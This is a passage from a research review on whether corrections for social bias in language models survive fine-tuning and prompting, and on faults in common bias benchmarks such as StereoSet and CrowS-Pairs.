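Steed and colleagues tested the hypothesis on RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter model similar to BERT. They fine-tuned it for two tasks. The first was to predict which of 28 occupations a person had from an online biography, using over 400,000 biographies with the pronouns removed. The second was to decide whether a comment from Wikipedia's discussion pages was toxic, using about 130,000 comments. For the second task, they checked how often the classifier flagged harmless comments as toxic when they contained any of 50 terms for groups, such as "gay" or "Muslim".

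They also measured the base model's bias before fine-tuning. For occupations, they compared the probabilities of sentences such as "she is a nurse" and "he is a nurse", adjusting for the model's general probability of each pronoun. For the toxicity task, they had the model complete sentences about each group and scored how negative the completions were.

They then altered the base model in several ways. They applied Sent-Debias, a projection method, at up to 50 times its usual strength. They also tried adding random noise to the word vectors. In the most drastic version, they started from random weights, so the model had no pretraining.

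Changing the base model made little difference to the occupation classifier's gender gaps. Sent-Debias reduced the base model's pronoun bias, but after fine-tuning, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to identify a surgeon correctly when the biography used "he" as when it used "she". Without pretraining, the classifier's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 80.4%, but its gaps across occupations still correlated at 0.93 with the original ones. A model with no pretraining can't have picked up stereotypes from general web text, so the biographies alone were enough to produce the gaps.

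The toxicity results were less clear. Adding noise or skipping pretraining modestly reduced the median bias. But the largest biases, such as the one against the word "gay", didn't fall and in some cases may have grown.

### How much the fine-tuning data explains

Before any of these changes, the base model's bias did correlate with the fine-tuned model's bias, at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for toxicity. Steed and colleagues suspected a common cause. Most nurses in web text are women, and so are most nurses in the biographies, so a model could learn the same stereotype from either source. To separate the two, they fitted a regression of this form:

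log(true positive rate for "she" / true positive rate for "he") = a × base model's pronoun bias + b × share of "she" biographies + other terms

For the unmodified model, the base model's bias alone explained only about 3% of the variation in the occupation gaps, while bias and the share of "she" biographies together explained 50%. Across all the pretrained versions, reducing the base model's bias by as much as Sent-Debias did for nurses was associated with a change of just 0.5% in the ratio of the two rates, compared with 6.5% for an extra ten percentage points of "she" biographies.

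Steed and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning explains most of the later bias fits the occupation task much better than the toxicity task. For toxicity, adding the share of a group's mentions that were toxic raised the explained variation from 7% to 29%, which leaves most of it unexplained. In the unmodified model, the coefficient was 0.59 for the base model's negativity and 0.65 for toxic mentions, so the fine-tuning data didn't clearly have more influence than the base model.

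### Why correcting the fine-tuning data also failed

Balancing the fine-tuning data barely changed the gaps, though it should have removed them if that data were the cause. Steed and colleagues deleted biographies with the more common pronoun until each occupation had as many "he" as "she" biographies. The pattern of gaps afterwards had a correlation of 0.94 with the original.

For the toxicity task, they removed mentions of the groups from the training comments. The table shows how closely the resulting pattern of bias matched that of the ordinary fine-tuned model:

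| Base model | Training comments unchanged | All mentions of the groups removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1 (by definition) | 0.93 |
| Not pretrained | 0.64 | 0.09 |

The original pattern disappeared only when the model had no pretraining and its fine-tuning data contained no mention of the groups. The pretrained model classified the word "gay" on its own as toxic, presumably because people often use it as an insult on the web. A model without pretraining picked up the same biases from even a few mentions in the comments.

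Correcting only the base model or only the fine-tuning data may not be enough. Biased fine-tuning data can teach a corrected model the bias again, and a biased base model can stay biased after fine-tuning on corrected data.

A correlation, however, shows whether the bias falls on the same groups, not how large it is. If every gap halved, the correlation would still be 1. The toxicity classifier without pretraining was also only 67.4% accurate, against 94.3% for the ordinary one, so the bottom row of the table helps to locate the bias but doesn't offer a usable remedy. In slides for their conference talk, Steed and colleagues recommended selecting data carefully at both stages, but they hadn't tested this.

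### Removing the clues to gender

Balancing the number of men and women is a crude correction, since it leaves the text of each biography unchanged. In *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) repeated much of the earlier experiment with BERT and found again that rebalancing the biographies didn't help. They then looked for common words whose vectors were close to "he" or "she" and deleted the top 75 from the biographies. This reduced the pretrained model's bias in every occupation.

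The pronouns had already been removed from the biographies, but other clues to gender remained, such as "mother". A classifier can't apply a stereotype about women to a biography that gives no sign of being about a woman, whether it learned the stereotype in pretraining or in fine-tuning. Thoroughly deleting such clues from the data can therefore block bias from both stages, at least when the task doesn't require the deleted words.

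The same approach failed for pretrained toxicity classifiers. As in the earlier study, deleting group names from the training comments helped only when the model had no pretraining. The likely reason is that the finished classifier still has to judge comments containing words like "gay", and if those words were deleted from its training comments, it relies on what it learned about them in pretraining.

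Baksi and colleagues' title therefore describes only one of their two tasks. They also say in the abstract that slight changes in how often words occur together have a significant effect on a pretrained model, which is hard to reconcile with the failed rebalancing. They don't report the occupation classifier's accuracy after the deletions, so it isn't clear whether the deletions made it less accurate.

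### One method from each stage

Sent-Debias might simply be a poor choice of correction. In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) tested it alongside two other methods, one from each stage, and applied all three to the base model before fine-tuning. For pre-processing, they used versions of the models pretrained with counterfactual data augmentation. For in-processing, they used Context-debias, which retrains the model so that the vectors of words like "nurse" are at right angles to those of words like "she". Sent-Debias was the post-processing method. They used two other models, BERT-large and ALBERT-large, and again had them classify biographies and toxic comments.

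None of the three methods consistently narrowed the gap in true positive rates between men and women after fine-tuning. Changing the fine-tuning data worked better. The researchers either deleted gendered words and names, using longer word lists than earlier studies had, or added a gender-swapped copy of each text with the same label. The smallest gaps came from using swapped text in both pretraining and fine-tuning, so correcting the base model did help when the fine-tuning data was also corrected.

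Sent-Debias did improve a different measure, how much a prediction changes when someone swaps the gendered words in a text. But Tokpo and colleagues note that they applied it to the vector for the whole text, which the classifier uses directly. This makes it more like part of the finished classifier than a correction that has to survive further training.

The corrections may have failed because they left traces of gender that the models could use during fine-tuning. After Sent-Debias, a simple classifier could still predict, almost as accurately as before, which gender ALBERT associated with a stereotyped word. Tokpo and colleagues also argue that the pronoun test Steed and colleagues used is a poor way to judge Sent-Debias, because Sent-Debias changes the vectors without altering the model's inner layers. If they are right, the base model in the earlier study may have been less thoroughly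 debiased than it appeared. The objection doesn't affect the results for models without pretraining, which still show that biased data can create the gaps by itself.

### Corrections that partly carried over

A correction made during an earlier round of fine-tuning can last better. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa twice. They first trained it on one task with a correction for bias. They then replaced the final layer, which makes the decisions, and fine-tuned the whole model on other data without any correction.

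For hate speech, the correction penalised the model if deleting a word such as "Muslim" changed its prediction. The posts came from Gab, a social network, and Stormfront, a white-supremacist forum. The researchers tested the result on 77,000 artificial sentences that mention various groups. The score adds up how far the false positive rate for each group's term is from the overall rate, so lower is better.

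| Data for the two rounds | Second round only, no correction | Both rounds, no correction | Both rounds, correction in the first | Second round only, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab, then other Gab posts | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Stormfront, then Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Gab, then Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

When both rounds used Gab posts, much of the correction clearly survived. The evidence is weaker when the second round used posts from a different site. The score for Stormfront followed by Gab fell from 20.0 to 12.2, but 6.0 of those 7.8 points came from the extra round of training on hate speech, which lowered the score even without a correction. The remaining 1.8 points were less than the variation between runs. Correcting the bias in the final round worked best in all three cases.

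Dialect bias was an exception to that last pattern. The researchers tested classifiers on tweets in African-American English, all of which they assumed were harmless. A correction in the first round raised accuracy from 78.8% to 81.2%, while the same type of correction in the second round instead lowered it to 77.5%. An early correction can therefore work better than a later one if the later dataset is poorly suited to learning the correction.

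For gender bias, the first round of training used biographies, and the second taught the model to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The performance gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences was 8.0 points with no first round, 10.5 after an uncorrected first round and 9.3 after a corrected one. Some of the correction seems to have carried over, but the first round widened the gap by more than the correction narrowed it.

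Freezing the main part of the model and training only the new final layer sometimes protected a correction. But when the second round used Stormfront, freezing reduced accuracy on harmless news sentences about various groups from 81.2% to 64.6%. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen model is less flexible, so the classifier relies on simple clues such as the names of groups.

They also suggest why a correction can survive ordinary fine-tuning. After the corrected first round, the model relied less on the names of groups, and small changes to its weights had less effect on that reliance, so the second round didn't immediately restore it. Sent-Debias removes a direction from the vectors without teaching the model to do any task fairly, which may be why it had less lasting effect on the biographies.

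Correcting three biases in one model was less reliable. Some combinations reduced more than one bias on later tasks, but others did worse than no correction. Even with models this small, researchers are still some way from a single base model whose corrections all carry over to every later task.

### When the next step is a prompt

Many companies never fine-tune a model and only write prompts for it. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple (2025) studied how bias carries over in this setting. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B.

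They used 3,160 sentences from a test set called WinoBias, each with two occupations and a pronoun. An example of this kind of sentence is "The mechanic called the nurse because she was late". Half the sentences are ambiguous, like this one, and half have only one sensible reading. For each occupation, the measure is

selection bias = share of "he" sentences in which the model picks the occupation − share of "she" sentences in which it does

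If a model picks "mechanic" in 70% of the "he" sentences and 30% of the "she" sentences, its selection bias for mechanics is 40 points. Sivakumar and colleagues calculated this bias first from the model's ordinary word probabilities, then from its answers to a multiple-choice prompt that also offered "Unknown". Earlier studies had mostly measured bias one way in the base model and another way in the task, so a weak correlation between the two biases could have been due to the difference in measures.

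The two sets of results had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model, whether or not the prompt included worked examples. Having the model reason step by step made no real difference. The correlation stayed at 0.90 or above with up to 100 examples in the prompt, including ones chosen to contradict the stereotypes. On BBQ questions, the correlation was at least 0.99 for socioeconomic status and 0.98 for age, but the lower limits were only 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality.

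The amount of bias can change even when the correlation is high. The average selection bias of Llama 3 70B fell from 22.0 points to 9.9 when it answered multiple-choice questions, even though the correlation was 0.94. An earlier version of the work, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024), also tested prompts that told Llama 3 8B either to promote gender equality or to embrace misogyny. Its average bias was 25.8 points with the first instruction and 32.8 with the second, compared with 27.8 for a neutral prompt, but the correlation was at least 0.96 each time. The prompts changed how strongly jobs leaned towards men or women, but not which way they leaned.

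### Prompt fixes that worked on one model and failed on another

Sivakumar and colleagues then tried several prompts designed to reduce bias. A plain instruction to be fair lowered the average bias of Llama 3 8B only slightly, and two kinds of self-revision raised it slightly, to as much as 29.6 points. Two other methods had much larger effects. Causality-based debiasing first asks the question with neutral placeholders and then asks it again with the original words. Anti-stereotyping puts statements such as "All flutists are men" before the question. The table gives the correlation with the model's original bias:

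| Model | Ordinary prompt | Causality-based debiasing | Anti-stereotyping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.94 | 0.88 | −0.80 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.98 | 0.69 | −0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.98 | 0.95 | −0.56 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Causality-based debiasing reduced the average bias of Llama 3 8B from 27.8 points to 5.7, but it left the original pattern almost intact in the other three models. Anti-stereotyping produced negative correlations in three models, meaning it tended to replace each stereotype with its opposite, and had little effect on the pattern in Falcon. It also lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 98.4% to 80.5% on clear sentences that fit a stereotype.

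Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that models with better reasoning respond better to such prompts. Four models are too few to establish this, and the results from these four don't fully fit it. Llama 3 70B did best on a test of knowledge and reasoning, but causality-based debiasing changed its pattern much less than the 8B model's.

### Why the two results can both be true

The Apple study tested prompting and the work on RoBERTa tested fine-tuning, which is why their results seem to contradict each other. Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so the model keeps whatever associations it already had with nurses. Fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of biographies changes the weights to fit a new dataset, which has its own skew.

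Changing the weights doesn't always erase a bias, though. Sivakumar and colleagues compared Mistral and Falcon before and after instruction training, which also changes the weights. The before-and-after correlations were 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon, while the average bias fell from 40.9 to 34.1 points in Mistral and from 30.9 to 29.5 in Falcon. What the later training teaches probably matters more than whether it changes the weights. An occupation classifier learns directly from thousands of examples how nurses and surgeons differ, but general instructions may teach a model little about this.

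The studies also provide different kinds of evidence. Steed and colleagues changed the base model and observed what happened after fine-tuning, while Sivakumar and colleagues measured a correlation and explicitly made no claim about causes. This difference matters because Steed and colleagues found that debiasing the base model hardly helped, even though they also found positive correlations that alone would have suggested it would.

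Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that fairer base models are the most direct solution. This is plausible for prompted models, since they get no further training that could undo the correction. Karvonen and Marks provide some direct support, since they narrowed the gaps in prompted hiring decisions by editing internal representations. But the Apple results give little reason to expect that a fairer base model will be enough if a company then fine-tunes it on the company's own biased records.

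### Tests on newer models

The strongest recent evidence that a correction can survive fine-tuning comes from Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*. They debiased versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi-3 with questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", to which the model could answer "women" or "men". Their method minimises

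λ₁ × log P(stereotyped answer) − λ₂ × log P(other answer) + λ₃ × (difference between the two probabilities)² + λ₄ × change on neutral prompts

The first two terms make the stereotyped answer less likely and the other answer more likely. On their own they could reverse the stereotype, so the third term pushes the two probabilities towards equality by penalising their squared difference. If "women" has a probability of 0.30 and "men" 0.10, the squared difference is 0.04, and it falls to zero when both are 0.20. The last term keeps the model's behaviour on unrelated text close to the original.

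Arzaghi and colleagues then used the models for tasks such as predicting credit risk and employment. In most settings, the debiased models made fairer decisions with no significant loss of accuracy. The researchers chose each final model for its accuracy alone, so they weren't selecting versions that happened to look fair.

This study is an intervention, like the RoBERTa study, and it reached a more hopeful result on much larger models. The settings with fine-tuning are the real test of whether a correction lasts, because in the others the language model only supplied vectors to a separate classifier and was not retrained. The subject matter may also have helped, since both the debiasing questions and the later tasks were about money and work. Jin and colleagues' correction also survived best when the later data resembled the earlier data.

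Other recent work shows that the outcome depends on the model. *GRADIEND* (2025) tests a debiasing method that changes a model's weights, applying it before or after fine-tuning on a pronoun task. In GPT-2, fine-tuning after debiasing erased the correction. In most of the other models, fine-tuning alone reduced bias, and debiasing before or after it made little difference. Debiasing last prevented fine-tuning from overwriting the correction, and in seven of ten cases it did not affect task performance. But a company that debiases last has to repeat the work for every model it fine-tunes, whereas it could reuse a debiased base model. The comparison covered only older, smaller models.

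Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) report in *RobustDebias* that fine-tuning often amplifies social bias in BERT models, because ordinary training minimises the average error. Their remedy adapts distributionally robust optimisation, which generally concentrates on the groups with the highest error. A developer who used it would correct bias during fine-tuning, without relying on an earlier correction to last.

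For chat models, the later steps are instruction and preference training. Yahia and colleagues found that these steps left overall stereotype scores roughly stable in the OLMo 2 models they studied, even at 13 billion parameters. Such training might also leave corrected associations intact, but a correction usually involves far less training than the pretraining that created the stereotype, so it could be more fragile. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports that its correction transfers between variants of a model, and takes this to confirm that bias persists through fine-tuning. The transfer suggests that the variants store the bias in similar ways, but it is only indirect evidence about whether a corrected model would stay corrected.

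A later correction has to overcome what the model learned earlier. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, the Fraunhofer team got mostly disappointing results from fine-tuning on debiased text, and concluded that such text needs to target the biases a model already has. They warn that too much of it may make the model overcorrect or forget other things it has learned.

A direct test for chat models would take two copies of the same base model, debias one, and then give both the same instruction and preference training. None of these studies did this. Until someone does, a developer who starts from a debiased base model can only find out whether the correction lasted by measuring the bias again after each round of training.

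## Can the tests tell whether a correction worked?

Remeasuring a model's bias after each round of training helps only if the test is sound. Many common bias tests have serious faults. Some contain items that don't measure a stereotype, some disagree with each other, some give different results when a researcher rewords them, and some score a model higher when it gets worse. A faulty test can hide a bias, suggest one that isn't there, or make a correction that did nothing look effective.

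### Items that don't measure a stereotype

One item in StereoSet begins "I really like Norweigan salmon", with the nationality misspelled. The model then has to prefer one of two sentences. In one, an exchange student became the star of the school's art shows and drama performances, and in the other, the student became the star of its football team. StereoSet lists this as a test of racial stereotypes, although the item names no disadvantaged group and neither sentence is related to salmon.

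Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, looked for such faults in StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and the pronoun tests WinoBias and Winogender. Four of the researchers labelled a random sample of 100 items from each test, except Winogender, for which they labelled all 120.

| Test | Items without faults | Items without faults, or with only basic errors such as spelling |
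|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, single sentences | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, sentences after a context | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, items that grammar alone can settle | 38% | 48% |
| WinoBias, items that need world knowledge | 22% | 28% |
| Winogender | 58% | 59% |

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs have flaws that careful proofreading would not fix. One CrowS-Pairs item compares "Vince was poor so he had very little money" with the same sentence using "rich" instead of "poor". Any competent model should prefer the first, but the test counts that choice as a stereotype. Suppose 20 of 100 pairs have this fault, and the sensible sentence in each is the stereotyped one. An unbiased model would choose the stereotyped sentence in all 20 of those pairs and in half of the other 80, for a score of 60. A correction could bring that model to the supposedly neutral score of 50 only by making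 it write nonsense or by reversing some stereotypes.

Other faults hide bias. A CrowS-Pairs item about betting on a Scottish or an American horse involves no harmful stereotype, so a model's preference there is mostly noise. If half the items in a test were like this, a model that preferred the stereotype in 80% of the valid pairs would score only about 65%.

StereoSet also changes the description instead of the group. It can compare "The mother was caring" with "The mother was mean", but this pair can't detect the harmful belief that mothers are more caring than fathers. The number of items per attribute is also uneven. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) points out that a model can therefore look fairer overall by improving on the attributes with the most items, even if it is still biased on religion or gender.

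A faulty item can still be useful. In one pair, Asian people are "usually good at math" and white people are "usually ok at math". The sentences differ in both the group and the adjective, but the pair probably still detects a stereotype. Researchers also use the same items before and after a correction, so some of the faults cancel out when they compare the scores. This makes the comparison more reliable than either score alone, unless the correction changes how the model handles the faulty items.

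### Measures that disagree

Many early debiasing researchers assumed that reducing bias in a model's vectors would reduce bias in the systems built on them. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested this with word2vec and fastText word embeddings. They made the embeddings more or less biased by removing up to 5% of the training text or by moving the finished vectors. They measured each version with the word-embedding association test, then used it to build a system for either working out whom a pronoun refers to or detecting hate speech. If the association test predicted bias in these systems, its scores should have risen and fallen with that bias.

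They did so only in a few settings. For pronouns, the correlation was moderate with word2vec but not significant with fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from fragments of the word. For English hate speech, the result depended on how the researchers had changed the bias. When they moved the finished vectors, a higher association score went with a larger gender gap in the share of hateful posts the system caught, but when they changed the training text, it went with a smaller gap. A researcher who had used only one of these methods would have drawn the wrong general conclusion.

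The tests disagree partly because they use different words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with association tests built from the words in the pronoun and hate-speech tests. The correlation became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed close to zero for hate speech. An embedding with an association score of zero still had a gap of about 0.1 on the pronoun test, whose accuracy measure runs from 0 to 1.

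*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found the same dependence. An intrinsic measure that had correlated strongly with bias on a task explained only 2.5% of the variation in that bias when the researchers calculated the measure on a different dataset. This limits what a developer can learn from an intrinsic score, because the finished system will have to handle text that nobody has matched to the test.

Intrinsic measures also give results that conflict with one another. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) studied templates that researchers had chosen because they seemed to carry no meaning of their own, such as "This is the ___". Delobelle and colleagues used templates to measure BERT's gender bias on 20 random sets of occupations. Two sound templates should give the highest bias scores to the same sets, but the scores from "There is the ___" and "The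 ___ is there" showed almost no correlation.

They then compared several measures across five models of the BERT family. One variant of the association test correlated strongly with gender gaps in classifying biographies by occupation, while CrowS-Pairs correlated less strongly. Five related models are too few to show which measure is best, and Delobelle and colleagues sensibly recommend testing fairness on the task itself.

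Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, argue that nobody should expect the two kinds of measure to agree. A model's associations with a group and its accuracy for members of that group are different properties, and one can change without the other. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title and describes a field that increasingly treats bias as a set of context-dependent measurements.

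### Rewording the question

A small change in wording can also change a bias test's result. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) rewrote the templates of four bias tests while keeping the content similar. For example, "The situation makes her feel angry" might become "She is feeling angry due to the situation". They ran the old and new versions on RoBERTa.

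The sentiment test measured whether the model rated sentences about men as significantly more positive than the same sentences about women, or the reverse. Of 40 reworded templates, 13 gave a different result from the original. The gender difference disappeared in nine, appeared in three and reversed in one.

In another test, a model must decide whether a sentence such as "An accountant bought a car" implies that a man, or a woman, bought a car. The correct answer is always that the person's gender can't be determined from the sentence. Changing the sentence template from active to passive voice moved the gender gap in the share of correct answers from −11.4 to 17.5 percentage points, reversing the direction of the bias.

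The largest changes came in a test of which personality traits the model associates more with men than with women:

| Wording | Positive traits linked more with men | Negative traits linked more with men |
|---|---|---|
| "___ is [trait]" | 21.7% | 21.1% |
| "___ was [trait]" | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| "___ can be described as [trait]" | 6.1% | 2.7% |

Under every wording, the share for positive traits is within about 4 points of the share for negative ones, so the model treats the two kinds of trait much alike. The wording mostly changes how strongly the model connects men with any description at all. Someone who used only the past tense would therefore conclude that the model links good qualities with men, while someone who used only the longest wording would conclude the opposite. Comparing the two columns gives a much steadier result than reporting either alone.

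*The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022) found similar instability with more models and more varied rewordings. In *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2024) found the problem in larger chat models too. When they changed the instructions, worked examples and debiasing phrases in their prompts, the ranking of models by bias changed. A company that chose the least biased model using one prompt might have chosen another after a slight edit.

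### A perfect score for random answers

A program that flipped a coin for each of 200 StereoSet items would pick the stereotyped option about 100 times, giving it a stereotype score of about 50, which is ideal. It would also pick a meaningful option over the meaningless one only half the time, so its language modelling score would be about 50 and its combined iCAT score would be about 50 × 50 / 50 = 50. Chance affects scores more in smaller tests. On the 105 religion items in CrowS-Pairs, coin flips would usually give a score between 40 and 60.

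Few corrections destroy a model so completely, but partial damage also improves the stereotype score. For example, if a correction makes a model's answers random on half the items, a stereotype score of 62 falls to (62 + 50) / 2 = 56, although the model is no fairer on the other half. The damage is visible in the language modelling score, which falls from 90 to 70.

Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, looked for such damage in BERT, GPT-2 and two other models. They tested five methods, which between them cover all three stages. Counterfactual data augmentation changes the training text. Extra dropout changes the training procedure by switching off more of the network at random. INLP, Sent-Debias and Self-Debias act on the trained model. These are the gender results for GPT-2, where lower perplexity means better prediction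 of ordinary text:

| Method | StereoSet stereotype score | CrowS-Pairs stereotype score | Perplexity | Language modelling score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7 | 56.9 | 30.2 | 91.0 |
| Data augmentation | 64.0 | 56.9 | 35.3 | 90.4 |
| Extra dropout | 63.4 | 57.6 | 37.4 | 90.4 |
| INLP | 60.2 | 53.4 | 42.5 | 91.6 |
| Self-Debias | 60.8 | 56.1 | 31.9 | 89.1 |
| Sent-Debias | 56.1 | 56.1 | 65.5 | 87.4 |

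Sent-Debias looks best on StereoSet, but it more than doubled the model's perplexity and hardly changed its CrowS-Pairs score. Random answers probably don't explain all of the StereoSet improvement. The language modelling score fell by 3.6 points, which would mean that about 9% of answers had become random if that were the only cause. That would lower the stereotype score by only about 1 point, but it fell by 6.6. However, the language modelling test is easy, since the meaningless option can be as odd as "our housekeeper is computer", and the perplexity suggests much more damage. Meade and colleagues conclude that such losses in language modelling ability make it difficult to tell whether a correction worked.

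Sent-Debias lowered GPT-2's CrowS-Pairs score for religion from 62.9 to 35.2, where 50 is neutral. The large drop was not an improvement on this measure, because the score moved from 12.9 points above neutral to 14.8 below it.

Self-Debias was the most consistent method. It brought BERT and GPT-2 closer to neutral for gender, race and religion on both stereotype tests, and it raised GPT-2's perplexity the least. However, it works only while a model is choosing words, so it can't correct a classifier that a developer builds on the model's vectors.

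A bias score can also improve for reasons other than the correction being tested. The researchers ran a whole-sentence version of the association test, in which a score nearer zero means less bias. Data augmentation, which swaps group terms, lowered GPT-2's average score for race from 0.448 to 0.139, but extra dropout, which swaps nothing, lowered it to 0.162. For gender, both methods raised the score, from 0.113 to 0.480 with data augmentation and 0.476 with dropout. Both involved further training on Wikipedia, so the training itself may have caused most of the change. The researchers could have checked this by including a model trained further on unaltered text, as the Fraunhofer team did in its three-way comparison.

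### Stories instead of trick questions

A better test would resemble what people do with a model. Few users ask a chatbot to guess, from almost no information, whether a boy or a girl is better at maths. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) call such questions "trick tests" and compare them with three more realistic tasks, in which models write a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do a certain job, a short profile of a worker who uses an AI product, and a paragraph for someone learning English.

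The researchers used 40 occupations and measured bias in three ways. Neutrality is the average gap between the shares of men and women in each job, ignoring its direction. Skew keeps the direction, so it is positive if the texts favour men overall. The stereotype measure is the share of texts that match the stereotype for the job minus the share that go against it. The measures can differ greatly, as three imaginary models show:

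| Share of men in the stories | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of engineers, 10% of nurses | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 20% of engineers, 20% of nurses | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 50% of engineers, 50% of nurses | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A correction that turned the model in the first row into the one in the second would remove the stereotype entirely, but four out of five characters would then be women.

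Lum and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM. Among the Llama models, the one with 13 billion parameters was the least biased on all three measures in the trick tests. Three measures on each of three writing tasks gave nine realistic comparisons, and the same model was the least biased in only two of them. A model picked at random from the three would have been the least biased in three of the nine, on average. The Flan-PaLM results were similar.

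The results of the realistic tasks didn't match each other either. A company that tests a model's bedtime stories for bias therefore learns little about bias in its language exercises, even when both involve the same jobs and the same two genders. The study is small, its models date from 2023, and the researchers wrote the prompts instead of collecting them from users. But it casts doubt on any single general bias score, even one based on realistic writing.

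### When equal treatment is the wrong answer

Most bias tests reward a model for treating every group identically. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. But some differences matter. If a clothing store bans headwear at work, US law may require it to make an exception for a hijab, but not for a baseball cap.

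They wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the correct answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. Four sets concern facts, such as law and employment figures, and four concern values, such as which of two stereotyped remarks would do more harm. The study uses two scores:

difference awareness = correct distinctions / all questions that call for a distinction

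contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions made where the groups should be treated alike)

Suppose a model correctly distinguishes between the groups in 400 of the 1,000 questions that call for it, and wrongly does so in 100 of the other 1,000. Its difference awareness is 400/1,000, or 0.4, and its contextual awareness is 400/500, or 0.8. A model that always treated groups alike would have a difference awareness of 0.

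In late 2024, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored between 0.95 and 1 on BBQ and on DiscrimEval, a test of decisions such as loans and job offers. The same models rarely scored above 0.75 on the new questions. Among ten models, those with better general knowledge had higher contextual awareness but not higher difference awareness.

Wang and colleagues also tried four debiasing prompts on three of the larger models, and nearly all of them lowered difference awareness. One model had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but when told to be fair, it answered that neither men nor women were. On a conventional bias test, that change might have counted as an improvement.

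The questions about values need more caution. One set is about whether to make more effort to recruit Black or white Americans into certain jobs, and people who oppose affirmative action will disagree with some of its "correct" answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and advise users to choose the sets whose values they share instead of averaging all eight.

### What newer models do

In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the four sets about values to ten models, including the recent Kimi-K2.6, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.6-Luna. They suspected that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier rule. Their method therefore has the model decide whether group membership should matter in the situation before it answers the question.

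This gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. The other methods included a plain question, a request to review the answer for bias, and a prompt with two solved examples from the same set. The two examples worked very well on GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.6-Luna but often made two small Qwen3 models worse. A low score on the plain question may therefore reflect how the question was asked as much as what the model can do.

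Zhang and colleagues also looked for the two rules inside some of the models. They found the neurons whose activity changed most when the prompt said that group differences mattered, and switched them off. Difference awareness then fell by an average of 17%, much more than when they switched off random neurons. This supports the idea that the ability is present. But higher difference awareness is an improvement only if the model doesn't also start to distinguish between groups where it shouldn't, so interpreting the score requires looking at contextual awareness too.

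Among the older tests, the multiple-choice questions in BBQ and the decisions in DiscrimEval were already close to saturated for the best models of 2024, so researchers can now learn little about a new model from a near-perfect score. They can still use BBQ to distinguish between small models, and to detect a correction that makes a model evasive if they report accuracy on the clear questions. CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet are not saturated. Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.1 on CrowS-Pairs in the Fraunhofer experiments, but so many items are faulty that it is hard to tell how much of the distance from 50 is bias. Both tests also require word probabilities, which companies often don't provide for their chat models.

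### Weak tests behind both verdicts

Some of the evidence that single-stage fixes fail comes from these weak tests. Chand, Baca and Ferrara used StereoSet to conclude that most corrections didn't significantly improve their target, and the Fraunhofer team relied partly on CrowS-Pairs to find that debiased text had no consistent benefit. Noise in such tests can easily hide a real improvement. A model that scores 63 on 105 pairs has a margin of error of about 9 points in either direction, so the test could miss a useful correction of 5 points. These results therefore don't rule out an improvement.

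Disagreement between measures could also explain why some corrections seem to wear off. In the experiments by Steed and colleagues, Sent-Debias might have improved RoBERTa's pronoun probabilities without affecting what the biography classifier would use, in which case fine-tuning would have had nothing to undo. The Apple study avoided this problem because it used a single measure.

But the classifier was still biased, and faulty stereotype items cannot explain its gender gaps. It is therefore fairly clear that correcting the base model was not enough for this task, but less clear why.

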